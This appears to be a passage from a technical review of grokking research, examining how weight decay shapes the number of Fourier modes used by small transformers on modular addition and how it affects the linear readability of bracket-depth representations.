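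Studies that find only a few frequencies soon after generalisation also fit Schiffman's account, because the core is compact at that stage. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, a transformer trained on addition modulo 97 had 98.5% of its embedding energy in five frequencies after it generalised. One of the five was frequency zero, a constant rather than a mode, so the network had four main modes out of a possible 48. The result comes from one random seed.

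Weight decay can also make each neuron simpler while the network as a whole uses more modes. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a "sparsification effect" in which decay (ω = 2) prunes each neuron's weaker frequencies until it responds to almost only one. This is compatible with core growth because a layer can have many more neurons than modes. If each of the 512 neurons in one of Schiffman's MLP layers had a single frequency, each of the 26 modes could still have about 20 neurons.

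The result hardest to reconcile with core growth is from Nanda and colleagues' main network, which trained for 26 decay timescales after the end of cleanup and still relied on five of its 56 frequencies. At a similar age, around epoch 9,600, Schiffman's networks had reached the stage at which some core dimensions exceeded 53. Counting methods may explain part of the difference, since Nanda and colleagues looked for strong frequencies and Schiffman's mode count includes weak ones. But deleting everything outside the five frequencies from the logits lowered the loss of Nanda and colleagues' network, so any weaker modes it had were not helping with the answer.

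Schiffman's networks had a second layer, a larger share of the data, a smaller modulus, dropout and random batches, whereas Nanda and colleagues used all the training pairs at every step. Any of these differences could matter, but dropout and random batches seem the most suggestive because they add noise. A mode has to pass through several weight matrices, and if it is missing from all of them, adding a little of it to one matrix barely changes the output. The gradient then barely strengthens the mode, and weight decay removes whatever trace of it appears. Noise could make a missing mode large enough for the gradient to strengthen it, while a network trained without noise might keep only the few modes it learned first, even if more modes would allow smaller weights. Nobody has tested this. Running Schiffman's branches with full batches and no dropout would show whether core growth depends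 on noise.

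## Why the smallest weights can mean the most redundancy

Weight decay can lead a network to use more modes than it needs, even though it penalises large weights. Schiffman's explanation is that a network can reach a given margin with a smaller weight penalty by spreading it across many modes. For example, if two numbers must add up to 1, choosing 1 and 0 gives a sum of squares of 1, while choosing 0.5 and 0.5 gives only 0.5. The same reasoning implies that, for modular addition, the network with the smallest weights uses every available mode.

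### The argument and its premises

Suppose a network scores each candidate answer c by adding up modes, where the mode with frequency k has an amplitude α_k that is zero or positive:

score(c) = Σ α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Schiffman then relies on four premises:

1. After generalisation the loss is negligible, so weight decay dominates what happens to the weights.
2. Training therefore heads for the minimum-norm solution, the setting of the weights with the smallest sum of squares that still achieves the required margin.
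3. The sum of squared weights equals Σα_k², because each mode has its own nearly perpendicular share of the weights.
4. The margin is Σα_kψ_k, where ψ_k = 1 − cos(2πk/p).

Together these turn training into a small optimisation problem, which is to minimise Σα_k² while keeping Σα_kψ_k at or above a required margin δ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(Σα_kψ_k)² ≤ (Σα_k²)(Σψ_k²)

so Σα_k² can never be smaller than δ²/Σψ_k². It reaches that minimum only when the amplitudes are proportional to the ψ_k. Every ψ_k is positive, so the cheapest solution uses every mode.

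For odd p, Σψ_k² is 3p/4, which is 39.75 for p = 53. With a required margin of 1, the smallest sum of squared amplitudes using all 26 modes is 1/39.75, or about 0.025. The best single mode, k = 26, has ψ = 1.998 and needs an amplitude of 0.50, so its squared amplitude is about 0.25. Using every mode therefore makes the sum about ten times smaller, although mode 26 gets about 285 times the amplitude of mode 1.

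Schiffman notes that using several modes reduces the weight penalty less if the modes share weights. With two equally useful modes and a margin of 1, the penalty is 1 for one mode alone and (1 + s)/2 for an even split, where s measures how much the two overlap. The split's penalty is 0.5 if they don't overlap and 0.95 if s = 0.9. The modes need not overlap at p = 53, because 26 modes take up only 52 of the 128 activation dimensions.

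### The margin against every wrong answer

The quantity ψ_k compares the correct answer only with its neighbours, c + 1 and c − 1. Cross-entropy penalises any wrong answer that scores close to the correct one, so a margin over the neighbours is not enough for a low loss. With k = 26 alone, for example, the neighbours score 1 less than the correct answer, but answers off by two score only 0.0035 less. Even the solution with all 26 modes has a margin of just 2/3 over every answer except the neighbours.

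We can repair this by requiring a margin of 1 over every wrong answer. The calculation that follows is our own and not from Schiffman's paper. An answer that is off by d imposes the condition

Σ α_k (1 − cos(2πkd/53)) ≥ 1

and there are 26 such conditions, because being off by d and by −d comes to the same thing.

The problem is symmetric. Multiplying every frequency by the same nonzero whole number s, modulo 53, only shuffles the modes, because 53 is prime. If we move each amplitude to its shuffled position, the wrong answers get the same scores as before in a different order. So if the old amplitudes met all 26 conditions, the new ones do too, with the same weight norm.

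Averaging any amplitudes that meet the conditions over all 26 shuffles gives every mode the same amplitude, because each mode takes each position once. The averaged amplitudes still meet the conditions, which are linear in the amplitudes. If the original amplitudes were not all equal, averaging also reduces the sum of their squares, because the square of an average of unequal numbers is less than the average of their squares. Equal amplitudes are therefore the single best solution.

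For any wrong answer, the terms 1 − cos(2πkd/53) add up to 26.5 over the 26 modes. If all the modes have equal amplitude, each needs only 1/26.5, or about 0.038, to put the correct answer ahead by 1, and the squared amplitudes sum to about 0.037. A single mode with amplitude 1 always leaves some wrong answer only 0.007 below the correct one, so it needs an amplitude of about 142 to reach the same margin, which is about 20,000 when squared.

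Correcting the margin premise therefore makes the case for redundancy much stronger, and the argument no longer needs a fixed margin. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores and has the same value for all the shuffled networks, so minimising cross-entropy plus a penalty on Σα_k² gives equal amplitudes at any penalty strength.

Most of the reduction in cost comes from the first few modes, though. Four modes with equal amplitudes, k = 1, 4, 14 and 23, bring the cost down from 20,000 to 0.77. Once a network has a handful of well-chosen modes, adding the other 22 lowers the cost further, but by far less than the first few did.

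### How the cost of a mode grows

The premise that the norm equals Σα_k² is harder to defend, because a mode's effect on the scores in a transformer depends on the product of its strengths in the weight matrices it passes through. The premise would be right if each mode's amplitude depended on only one group of weights and everything else stayed fixed.

If an amplitude A is the product of two weights u and v, the penalty u² + v² has a minimum of 2A, reached when the weights are equal. This minimum grows in proportion to A instead of A². If A is the product of three weights, the minimum is 3A^(2/3), so doubling A raises it by only 59%. Doubling an existing mode's amplitude then adds less to the penalty than starting a new mode with amplitude A.

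The table gives our own figures for p = 53 with a margin of 1 over every wrong answer. The figures omit the constant factors 2 and 3 and are comparable only within a row.

| Cost of a mode with amplitude A | One mode | Four modes | All 26 modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A² (one weight) | 20,000 | 0.77 | 0.037 |
| A (product of two weights) | 142 | 1.76 | 0.98 |
| A^(2/3) (product of three weights) | 27 | 2.31 | 2.93 |

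When the penalty is proportional to the amplitude, the modes used depend on which wrong answers the margin must cover. If the margin were required only over the neighbours, using mode 26 alone would give the smallest penalty, 0.50. When it is required over every wrong answer, adding up the conditions for all 26 kinds shows that the amplitudes must total at least 26/26.5, or 0.98. Only equal amplitudes achieve that total, so the solution still uses every mode.

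With three weights multiplied together, using the four modes gives a smaller weight norm than using all 26. Schiffman's conclusion therefore holds if a mode's amplitude behaves like a single weight or a product of two, but can fail if it behaves like a product of three or more. The latter seems likely in a transformer, since even a one-layer model has an embedding table, an output matrix and at least one layer in between. Using only a few modes would also fit the three to five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found at p = 113. But no single power describes a real transformer, because its residual stream lets signals skip layers and its attention mechanism multiplies activations together.

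The total norm may not measure how strongly a network computes. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) rescaled the weights after every step to keep their total norm fixed. The networks still generalised on modular addition, but took exponentially longer at higher norms. Layer normalisation, which rescales activation vectors to a standard size, altered this effect. It removes much of the link between weight size and output size, so weights can shrink without weakening the modes they carry. Truong and colleagues found that in networks with layer normalisation, only the norm of the output matrix was still a consistent marker of when generalisation happened.

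Tracking the sum of squared weights and the margin while the core grows would be a direct test. If Schiffman is right, a network with 26 modes should reach the same margin with smaller weights than it did with a few modes.

### Published results on margins and rank

The closest mathematical result supports the idea that the best network uses every mode. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, studied a network with one hidden layer, in which neuron i contributes

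(u_i[a] + v_i[b])² w_i[c]

to the score of answer c. The vectors u_i, v_i and w_i are its weights. They asked which weights give the largest margin for a fixed total norm, which is the same problem as finding the smallest norm for a fixed margin. Their margin is the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer, on whichever pair of inputs has the smallest lead, so it covers every wrong answer.

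They proved that if the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, then in every solution with the largest possible margin, each neuron uses only one frequency and each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies has at least one neuron. For p = 53, a largest-margin network with at least 208 neurons would use all 26 frequencies.

The theorem uses an unusual norm, which adds up the cubes of the neurons' sizes instead of their squares. If we double all of a neuron's weights, its output grows eightfold, and so does its cubed size. The cubed size is therefore proportional to the output, as in the middle row of the table, and both calculations imply that all modes should be present. The neuron's squared size would only quadruple. The theorem doesn't cover the ordinary sum of squares, which is the case in the bottom row.

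Morwani and colleagues also trained networks of this kind with the cubic penalty. The networks approached the predicted margin and contained all frequencies. A network with ReLU neurons (which output zero for negative inputs), trained on addition modulo 71 with a standard penalty on squared weights, came close to having one frequency per neuron. The typical neuron had about 90% of its power in its main frequency.

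Morwani and colleagues extended the same method to other finite groups, where the network must combine two elements, such as two ways of rearranging five objects. The counterparts of modes in these groups can differ in size, so no symmetry makes them all equivalent. For some groups, the solution with the largest margin uses only a subset of them. Redundancy in modular addition therefore depends partly on the unusual symmetry of the task.

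Other work finds that weight decay makes networks simpler by lowering the rank of their weights. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) trained a model to fill in the missing half of a 20 × 20 table of numbers. The full table had rank 3, meaning that it was the sum of three patterns, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. The model's answer was UVᵀ, the product of two weight matrices, and could have used up to ten patterns.

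At first the model fitted the known entries with many strong patterns and predicted the missing ones badly. Continued weight decay then shrank all but three of the patterns towards zero, and the model recovered the full table. This again happened because decay acts on the matrices being multiplied, U and V. The smallest sum of squares of U and V that gives a particular table is twice the sum of the table's singular values (the strengths of its patterns), so decay penalises each pattern in proportion to its strength. Attention layers also contain products of weight matrices, so we might expect a similar effect there.

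This pressure opposes core growth, since a network needs an embedding table of rank at least 52 to use 26 modes. But the same weight decay penalty can lower rank in one task and raise it in another. In the table-filling task, three patterns were enough to match the known entries exactly, and extra patterns only increased the penalty. In modular addition, extra modes increase the margin, which lets the network make the existing modes weaker.

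A small change in how the norm is defined can also greatly change the minimum-norm solution. In *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) studied linear regression with far more features than data points, where only a few features affected the outcome. They built a family of norms with one adjustable constant. When the constant was just below 1, the minimum-norm solution was sparse and exactly right, but when it was just above 1, the solution was dense and no better than setting every coefficient to zero. Both solutions fitted the training data perfectly.

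Diagonal linear networks replace each regression coefficient with a product of weights. When such a network starts with very small weights, training finds the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which is usually sparse. Ordinary linear regression trained from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which usually isn't sparse. So knowing that training keeps weights small isn't enough to infer that a network will use many modes.

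### Slow drift along the zero-loss manifold

According to the first two premises, training keeps reducing the norm after the loss has become negligible. A large network usually has infinitely many settings of its weights that fit the training data perfectly. These settings form a surface, called the zero-loss manifold, in the space of all possible weights, and weight decay can move the network along this surface.

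Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, gives an example with two weights. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on a single example, x₁ = x₂ = 1 with the target 2, so any weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. Starting from (−1, 1), the model quickly reaches about (0, 2). Decay then pulls the weights towards zero, and we can split this pull into two parts:

−(0, 2) = −(1, 1) + (1, −1)

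Weight decay's pull on the weights has two parts. The first would lower w₁ + w₂, but the gradient of the loss opposes it. The second moves the weights along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 towards (1, 1), and nothing opposes it. That point has the smallest sum of squares on the line, and it also happens to give the correct sum for every input.

Musat proved that this holds more generally. Close to the zero-loss manifold, the gradient of the loss becomes perpendicular to the manifold, so the loss only keeps the network near it. Weight decay alone moves the network along the manifold, in the direction that reduces the weight norm fastest. The proof assumes squared-error loss, a smooth network with enough weights to memorise the data, infinitesimally small training steps and a weight decay coefficient close to zero.

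Boursier and colleagues independently proved a similar result that divides training into two phases. Over any fixed length of time, a network with sufficiently weak decay behaves almost as if it had none, and settles on the manifold. After a time of order 1/ω, it starts to drift along the manifold in the direction that reduces the norm fastest. In training steps, this time is of order 1/(ηω), the decay timescale.

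They allow a wider range of losses, but require the manifold to be smooth and the loss to rise steadily in every direction away from it. They also show only that the network ends up at points where moving slightly along the manifold would not reduce the norm to first order. Such a point need not have the smallest norm overall, so a network could stop at a solution with a few modes even if one with all 26 had smaller weights.

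Neither theorem applies directly to Schiffman's networks. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep reducing cross-entropy by making its weights larger, so no finite weights have zero loss. Boursier and colleagues explicitly exclude this case. Morwani and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that covers it for networks in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. As the penalty on the norm approaches zero, the best solution's margin approaches the largest possible for its norm. But the theorem doesn't show that training finds this solution.

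The evidence from trained networks is also strongest for a stage before core growth. Musat trained small two-layer networks on modular addition and compared each update with the direction along the zero-loss manifold that reduces the norm fastest. The two matched most closely while the networks were generalising, whereas core growth happens after the network has found a solution that works.

Weight decay also keeps the loss from disappearing completely. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), Pracher, de Jong and colleagues analyse squared-error loss with an ordinary penalty on squared weights. They describe how easily changes to the weights can alter the output in a given direction by a strength Λ. For a network with one hidden layer, if Λ stays fixed, the share of the target that remains unlearned in that direction is

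2ω/(Λ + 2ω)

with ω expressed in suitable units. If Λ is 100 times 2ω, about 1% of the target remains unlearned. If Λ equals 2ω, half of it does. Directions that the network represents weakly therefore keep the largest errors, and these errors can go on strengthening the features that would correct them.

This suggests another way for decay to add modes. In a simplified equation that Pracher and colleagues derive for a single mode, every frequency that appears in the target settles at a strength above zero, and the target for modular addition contains all the frequencies equally. Missing modes could then grow because decay leaves errors for them to correct, without any drift towards the smallest norm. The equation assumes that an error in a mode always strengthens that mode, and it ignores competition between modes. Squared error also favours adding modes, because its target is a score of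 exactly 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all the others. Matching those scores on every pair requires all the modes, whereas low cross-entropy only requires the correct answer to score well above the others.

### What AdamW minimises

All of these theories treat weight decay as a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Loshchilov and Hutter showed that decay in AdamW is not equivalent to such a penalty, so AdamW may not move toward the minimum-norm solution.

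Our own short calculation suggests that AdamW may instead behave as if it were minimising a weighted sum of squares, penalising weights with larger or noisier gradients more heavily. In the notation introduced earlier, AdamW changes a weight by −ηm/(√v + ε) − ηωw at each step. Suppose that training has settled, so that the two terms cancel on average, and that √v, the typical size of the gradient for that weight, is roughly constant and much larger than ε. The average gradient is then −ω√v·w, which is what a penalty of ½ω√v·w² would produce under plain gradient descent.

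In Musat's example, suppose that noise made √v three times as large for w₁ as for w₂. The weights would settle at (0.5, 1.5) instead of (1, 1), so both would still contribute. Likewise, if the penalty on each mode is its own multiple of α_k², the solution with the smallest total penalty still uses every mode, but gives smaller amplitudes to the modes with larger multiples. Weighted penalties alone therefore do not undermine Schiffman's conclusion, although this calculation assumes that √v stays constant, and in practice it changes as the network changes.

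Schiffman defends using a simple penalty by arguing that, after memorisation, the gradient of the loss has no consistent direction, so AdamW's gradient term averages to zero and only the decay remains. But if that were strictly true, nothing would stop the weights from shrinking to zero. The model therefore includes a correction that maintains the margin, which Schiffman assumes is the smallest change in the amplitudes that would do so. AdamW generally makes a different correction, because it divides each part of the gradient by its own √v. Schiffman's argument may explain how quickly the weights change, but it does not establish which solution they reach.

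### How quickly the modes should appear

Schiffman derives from the same model that the delay between memorising and generalising should be roughly proportional to 1/(ωp) when p is large, and experiments with different values of ω and p fit this well. However, the dependence on ω is weak evidence about modes, because Pracher and colleagues derive the same dependence from leftover errors and note that it also appears in linear models.

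We can also check the timing against the growth of the core. In the model, if decay reduces Σα_k² while the margin stays constant, a missing mode reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−t) of its final amplitude after t decay timescales. By epoch 2,000, 3.3 timescales after the split into two branches, every missing mode should have reached 96% of its final amplitude. Schiffman's experiments on grokking delays suggest a longer timescale of about 3,800 steps, which would still give 58%.

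The measured growth was slower. At epoch 2,000, removing 18 dimensions still brought accuracy near chance, which would be surprising if all 26 modes were at more than half their final strength. We would expect a slow start if amplitudes are products of weights, because the gradient barely strengthens a mode that is nearly absent from every matrix. A product of two weights would fit both observations, because it delays the growth of new modes while still making the full set the solution with the smallest weights. With a product of three or more, a very weak mode would tend to shrink to zero, and the network would need noise or leftover errors to add it.

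## Smaller weights, less readable representations: the bracket-counting experiment

Weight decay can also change how easily we can read a quantity from a network's activations. In a small transformer that counts brackets, stronger decay after generalisation made the answers slightly more accurate but the count much harder to recover with a linear probe.

### Counting brackets

In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) trained transformers to output the nesting depth at every position in a sequence of brackets. An opening bracket raises the depth by one and a closing bracket lowers it by one, so the depths for (()()) are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0. Each sequence has 24 brackets, so the depth can range from 0 to 12, and the network classifies each position as one of these 13 values.

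The network has two layers, 128-dimensional activations and about 150,000 weights. Xu trained it on only 50 sequences, tested it on 5,000 others, and used no dropout. With a learning rate of 0.001 and ω = 1, the decay timescale is 1,000 steps. Three networks with different starting weights first reached 95% test accuracy after 600, 1,000 and 1,400 steps.

A transformer can solve this task by paying equal attention to every bracket so far. If an opening bracket counts as +1 and a closing one as −1, equal attention gives their average, and multiplying the average by the number of brackets gives the depth. For example, after (() the average is 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives a depth of 1. Xu found that the networks' attention first focused on particular positions, then moved towards this equal pattern as the networks generalised.

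### Four strengths of weight decay

In April 2026, Xu reported what happened when copies of one generalising network continued from the same checkpoint with different values of ω:

| ω after the checkpoint | Test accuracy | Linear-probe R² for depth | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.973 | 0.987 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.972 | 0.898 | 17.7 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.851 | 15.3 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.709 | 14.3 |

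The weight norm is the square root of the sum of squared weights. R² is the share of the variation in depth that the probe explains, where 1 is a perfect reading. The probe's typical error is about 11% of the standard deviation of depth when R² is 0.987, and about 54% when R² is 0.709. But the network with the least readable depth had the lowest error rate, 1.5% against 2.7% for the copy trained without weight decay.

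Readability does not fall in proportion to the weight norm. Raising ω from 0 to 0.5 cut the norm by more than half and lowered R² by 0.09, while raising it from 1 to 2 cut the norm by only 7% but lowered R² by 0.14. If smaller weights only shrank all the activations by the same factor, R² would not fall, because an ordinary linear regression can compensate with larger coefficients, so the arrangement of the activations must have changed.

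The table doesn't separate the strength of decay from the amount of it. At this learning rate, the decay timescale is 2,000 steps for ω = 0.5 and 500 steps for ω = 2, the strongest decay, so the copy with ω = 2 goes through four times as many timescales in the same number of steps. The copy with ω = 0.5 might become just as hard to read if it trained for longer.

### Depth on a curve

Xu also trained a small nonlinear network to read depth from the same activations. Across three sets of starting weights, this probe reached an R² of 0.990 ± 0.003, while the linear probe reached 0.86 ± 0.01. The activations therefore still contain almost all the information about depth, but a linear probe can no longer recover as much of it.

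The way a network arranges the depths can greatly change a linear probe's R². Suppose all 13 depths are equally common and the network places them at equal intervals around half a circle. By our own calculation, a linear probe gets an R² of 0.98, because half a circle is close to a line. If the 13 points go around the whole circle instead, R² falls to 0.62, because depths 0 and 12 are now neighbours. Each depth still has its own point in both arrangements, so a nonlinear probe could recover it from either.

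The transformer can predict depth without arranging its activations along a straight line. Its output layer computes a separate linear score for each of the 13 depths and predicts the depth with the highest score. On a circle, each point scores highest along its own direction, so a linear classifier with 13 outputs could work well on activations where a linear regression does badly. "Less readable" here means that no single direction tracks depth as a number. That is a problem for a researcher looking for such a direction, but it doesn't necessarily hurt the network's predictions.

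The layout of the activations fits this explanation. Xu averaged the second-layer activations for each depth and compared a generalising network with one that had only memorised its training sequences. In the memorising network, one axis accounted for 81% of the variance in these averages. In the generalising network, the averages formed a smooth arc spread over more dimensions, and the leading axis accounted for 34%. A linear probe read depth better from the memorising network, with an R² of 0.95 against 0.71, so high linear readability does not show that a network has learned the rule.

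The figure of 0.71 is hard to reconcile with Xu's average of 0.86 ± 0.01 for generalising networks. It matches the value for the copy trained with ω = 2, so the network in the comparison may have been trained with stronger weight decay than those in the average. If so, part of the contrast with the memorising network comes from the extra decay rather than from generalisation.

The type of bracket at the current position also became harder to read, with the linear probe's score falling from 0.99 in the memorising network to 0.30 in the generalising one. Xu concludes that the generalising network discards surface details. This is plausible because a running count doesn't require a separate record of the latest bracket, but the network could instead have re-encoded the bracket type nonlinearly, as it did with depth. A nonlinear probe for bracket type would distinguish between these explanations.

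### Gradient and decay shares of an update

To find out what drives these changes, Xu looked for the dominant update direction, the one along which the weights move most over a given period. In the earlier bracket experiments, Xu saved the attention weights every 200 steps and subtracted each snapshot from the next, producing a series of updates with 131,072 numbers each. The singular value decomposition of a few consecutive updates then gives the dominant direction for that period. Three updates cover 600 steps, or 0.6 decay timescales.

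Each AdamW step is the sum of a gradient part and a decay part. To separate the causes of this movement, Xu projected both parts onto the dominant direction and compared their energy, or squared length. The gradient supplied 97.6% of the energy before generalisation and 5.3% at generalisation. The network therefore learned the rule mainly by following the gradient, but by the time its test accuracy rose, decay caused most of the movement along the dominant direction in its attention weights.

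Xu describes the dominant direction as driven by weight decay from then on. But once the weights stop shrinking, the gradient and weight-decay parts must cancel on average. They must then be equally long, so the gradient's share of the energy would return from near 5% to about 50%. The norms in the table suggest that the gradient does eventually counteract decay, since quadrupling ω from 0.5 to 2 lowered the weight norm by only 19%. The 5.3% therefore describes a period of rapid shrinkage around generalisation. A share close to half later in training would mean only that the gradient was offsetting weight decay, not that the network had started learning again.

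### Small steps and full removal

At this stage, moving the weights slightly along the dominant direction barely changes the network's output, but removing their component in that direction lowers accuracy by 0.58 ± 0.09. Removing the component in a random direction changed accuracy by less than 0.0001 in each of 20 trials, so Xu calls the dominant direction more than 4,000 times as important as a random one.

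In Xu's interpretation, weight decay selects directions in which the weights can shrink without harming the function, then moves the network along them. The two results are compatible because they involve changes of very different sizes. Suppose a network multiplies an input of +1 or −1 by a weight of 10 and answers according to the sign of the result. Shrinking the weight to 9.95 changes no answers, but setting it to zero makes every result zero, so the network can no longer distinguish the two inputs.

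On modular arithmetic, Xu (2026, *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*) moved the weights by 0.5% of the norm of the attention weights. Decay with ηω = 0.001 shrinks weights by that much in five training steps. If the bracket test used a change of similar size, its flatness shows that the network can tolerate roughly five training steps of decay, which is little evidence of what happens when the whole component disappears.

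Removing the dominant direction may also be a much larger change than it sounds. Weight decay always moves the weights directly towards zero, so if it causes most of the movement, the dominant direction should lie close to the line between zero and the current weights. Removing it would then delete a large part of all the attention weights at once. In 131,072 dimensions, the component of the weight vector along a random direction is typically only about 0.3% of the vector's length. The comparison with random directions therefore has the same weakness as the random control for the Markov-chain cores.

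This explanation also accounts for the stability of the dominant direction. Decay shrinks a set of weights without rotating it, so a direction that follows the weights should barely turn. Xu found that the dominant direction turned by 18 degrees, while the third-strongest turned by 52. Measuring the angle between the dominant direction and the weights would test the explanation directly, as would a better control that changes the weights by the same total amount in random directions.

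Removing the direction also does more than cut off information about earlier brackets. It leaves accuracy at roughly 40%. By our count, if every balanced sequence of 24 brackets is equally likely, always guessing the most common depth for each position would be right 57% of the time. On that assumption, the altered network does worse than one that ignores the brackets. Its later layers probably receive activations unlike any that occurred in training, which can happen with any large deletion.

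So the flatness and the damage are probably both real, but they don't establish that the network's algorithm lies in one special direction. A network that depends on its attention weights would show the same pattern if weight decay were just shrinking all of them together.

### Translating commands

Xu ran the same analysis on SCAN, a benchmark in which a network translates short English commands into actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. The transformer for this task was larger, with about 1.5 million weights, three layers to read the command and three to write the actions. Xu trained it on 2,048 examples.

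Removing the dominant direction lowered accuracy by 0.49 in networks that had generalised, but by only 0.03 in networks that had memorised. The memorising networks trained without weight decay, so this difference fits the idea that the direction follows the weights only when decay drives the updates. But if Xu measured accuracy on unseen commands, the memorising networks had less accuracy to lose, which would also make their drop smaller.

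Xu divides dominant directions into three classes, according to whether moving along them changes the output in a way that reflects the task, only compresses the weights, or does some of both. SCAN falls in the compression class. Its dominant direction turned by only 8 degrees, and the loss had a curvature of 0.001 along it, so the slope barely changed over a small step. Xu compares this with a curvature of 1.83 in a memorising network, but that figure is for weaker update directions, so the two measurements differ in both the network and the kind of direction.

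The bracket network is a mixed case, because a small move along its dominant direction affects deep and shallow positions differently. Xu found a clearer link to the task in modular addition, where the effect of a small move varied with the sum a + b, following a single Fourier frequency. The description "weight decay compresses along a flat direction" therefore fits SCAN best and modular addition worst. Xu tested only a few small tasks, so other tasks may not fit these classes.

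### What "compression" means

Xu calls the effect of continued weight decay "compression". In the bracket experiment, the term refers to a smaller weight norm and does not imply that the activations use fewer dimensions. The same network can have both smaller weights and a wider arc of depths.

Decay can lower the rank of a weight matrix at the same time. In one bracket network, the query matrix, which helps determine where attention goes, started with three leading singular values of about 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. After 20,000 steps with ω = 1, or 20 decay timescales, Xu found that the first was still about 1.24 while the second had fallen below 0.001. Without decay, the leading values stayed close together. Most of this change came after generalisation, so learning the rule did not require a nearly rank-one matrix.

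The counting method may explain why the network can lose so much rank here and still work. Attending equally to every bracket requires no elaborate matching between positions, so most of the query matrix is barely needed. The effect was weaker on SCAN, where a network has to pick out particular words. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) puts the ratio between the two leading singular values at around 1,000 for brackets and around 10 for SCAN after long training with weight decay.

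*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) reports that when transformers learned several kinds of modular arithmetic together, the weights followed a path through few dimensions during training, but each weight matrix in the finished network still had full rank. Compressing the matrices one at a time therefore lost accuracy that compression based on the training path could keep.

### Comparison with modular addition

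In both the bracket experiment and Schiffman's, copies of the same generalising network developed different internals depending on ω while still solving the task. The bracket networks trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for weight decay to change a representation after generalisation.

However, the experiments measure different kinds of change. Schiffman counted how many directions in the activations the network needs, whereas Xu measured linear readability, weight norms and directions in weight space. One direction in the weights can affect many directions in the activations. In Xu's modular-arithmetic networks, a small move along a dominant update direction shifted the activations in about 40 of 128 effective dimensions.

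The wider arc of depths is the closest match to core growth, but it comes from comparing a generalising network with a memorising one, so it mixes the effect of learning the rule with that of continued decay. The share of variance on the leading axis also doesn't measure how many dimensions the network relies on. Applying ACE to Xu's four copies would be a fairer comparison, although there would be little room for growth, because with 13 possible answers and a linear output step, at most 13 directions in the final layer can affect the output.

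In modular addition, core growth should make the answer easier for a linear probe to read, so lower linear readability is not evidence of core growth either. At p = 53, a linear probe for the answer as a number from 0 to 52 would get an R² of about 0.61 if the network used only the mode k = 1, and less than 0.01 if it used only k = 10. With a fully grown core, which uses all 26 modes, the network's codes for the 53 answers would span 52 dimensions. A linear regression could then match them to any list of 53 numbers, so the probe's R² would be 1. In the bracket networks, by contrast, stronger decay made depth harder to read.

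## When weight decay is switched off, lowered or delayed

A weight-decay schedule sets the strength of decay at each step of training. Schiffman's branching experiment compared the two simplest schedules after generalisation, constant decay and no decay. Other schedules lower decay gradually, start it late or apply it only for a while.

### Decay falls with the learning rate

Decay in AdamW depends on the product of the learning rate η and the weight decay coefficient ω, so lowering either one weakens it. A training run that lowers its learning rate towards the end therefore also weakens decay, even if ω never changes. If η and ω vary from step to step, decay alone multiplies a weight by about e^(−S), where S is the sum of ηω over all the steps and equals the number of decay timescales that have passed.

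Suppose the weight decay ω stays at 1 while the learning rate η falls linearly from 0.001 to 0 over 10,000 steps. The average learning rate is 0.0005, so the run covers 5 timescales instead of the 10 at a constant rate of 0.001. Decay alone would shrink a weight by 61% in the first 1,000 steps, but by only 5% in the last 1,000.

Lowering the learning rate η has a different effect from lowering the weight decay ω. The learning rate multiplies both the gradient and decay parts of the update, so lowering it slows both and leaves their balance roughly unchanged. Lowering ω weakens only the decay part, so the weights settle at a larger size.

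The product ηω seems to determine whether a network generalises within a given run. Pracher and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent, using many combinations of learning rate η and weight decay ω. The learning rate at which networks switched from memorising to generalising was roughly inversely proportional to ω. Among the runs that generalised, the median time to reach the 80% accuracy threshold was 0.92 decay timescales.

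### Preserving, halting and reversing

Switching weight decay off raises three separate questions: whether the network keeps the rule it learned, whether its internals stop changing, and whether the changes that decay caused are undone.

Networks usually keep the rule they learned, at least for a while. The bracket network stayed accurate without decay, and the rotations in Schiffman's modular-addition networks remained stable. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, covered in the next section, reports an exception in which a network trained without decay eventually lost its accuracy on new inputs.

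There is also good evidence for halting, since the modular-addition cores stayed compact once decay was off.

The evidence for reversal is weaker. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (Xu, 2026) claims that removing weight decay from the bracket network "reverses compression", raising the linear probe's R² from 0.85 to 0.99. But 0.85 is the final value for the copy that kept ω = 1, and the value at the checkpoint where the copies split is missing. R² was about 0.98 when the networks first generalised, so if the copies split soon afterwards, removing decay only prevented a fall. Removing decay reversed the change only if R² had already dropped by the time they split.

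The same problem affects the attention patterns. Attention was less uniform in the copy without decay, with an entropy of 2.15 against 2.27 (higher means more evenly spread). Xu concludes that the counting method "relaxes" towards attention on particular positions, but the copy's attention may never have become as uniform as that of the others.

No published experiment appears to have switched weight decay off after the core had grown and checked whether the core shrank. There is some reason to expect that it would not, because without decay nothing steadily removes a mode that already works. The gradient might strengthen some modes more than others, but if an ablation removed the strong ones, the weaker ones could still give the right answer, because accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest score. The necessary dimension could then stay high. Continuing Schiffman's fully grown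 networks from epoch 20,000 with ω = 0 would test this directly.

### Growing weights and growing margins

Without weight decay, nothing pulls the weights towards zero, and cross-entropy keeps falling as they grow. If a network adding modulo 113 gives the correct answer a logit 10 higher than every wrong answer's, the loss is about 0.005. Doubling every logit changes no predictions, but it increases the gap to 20 and lowers the loss to about 0.0000002.

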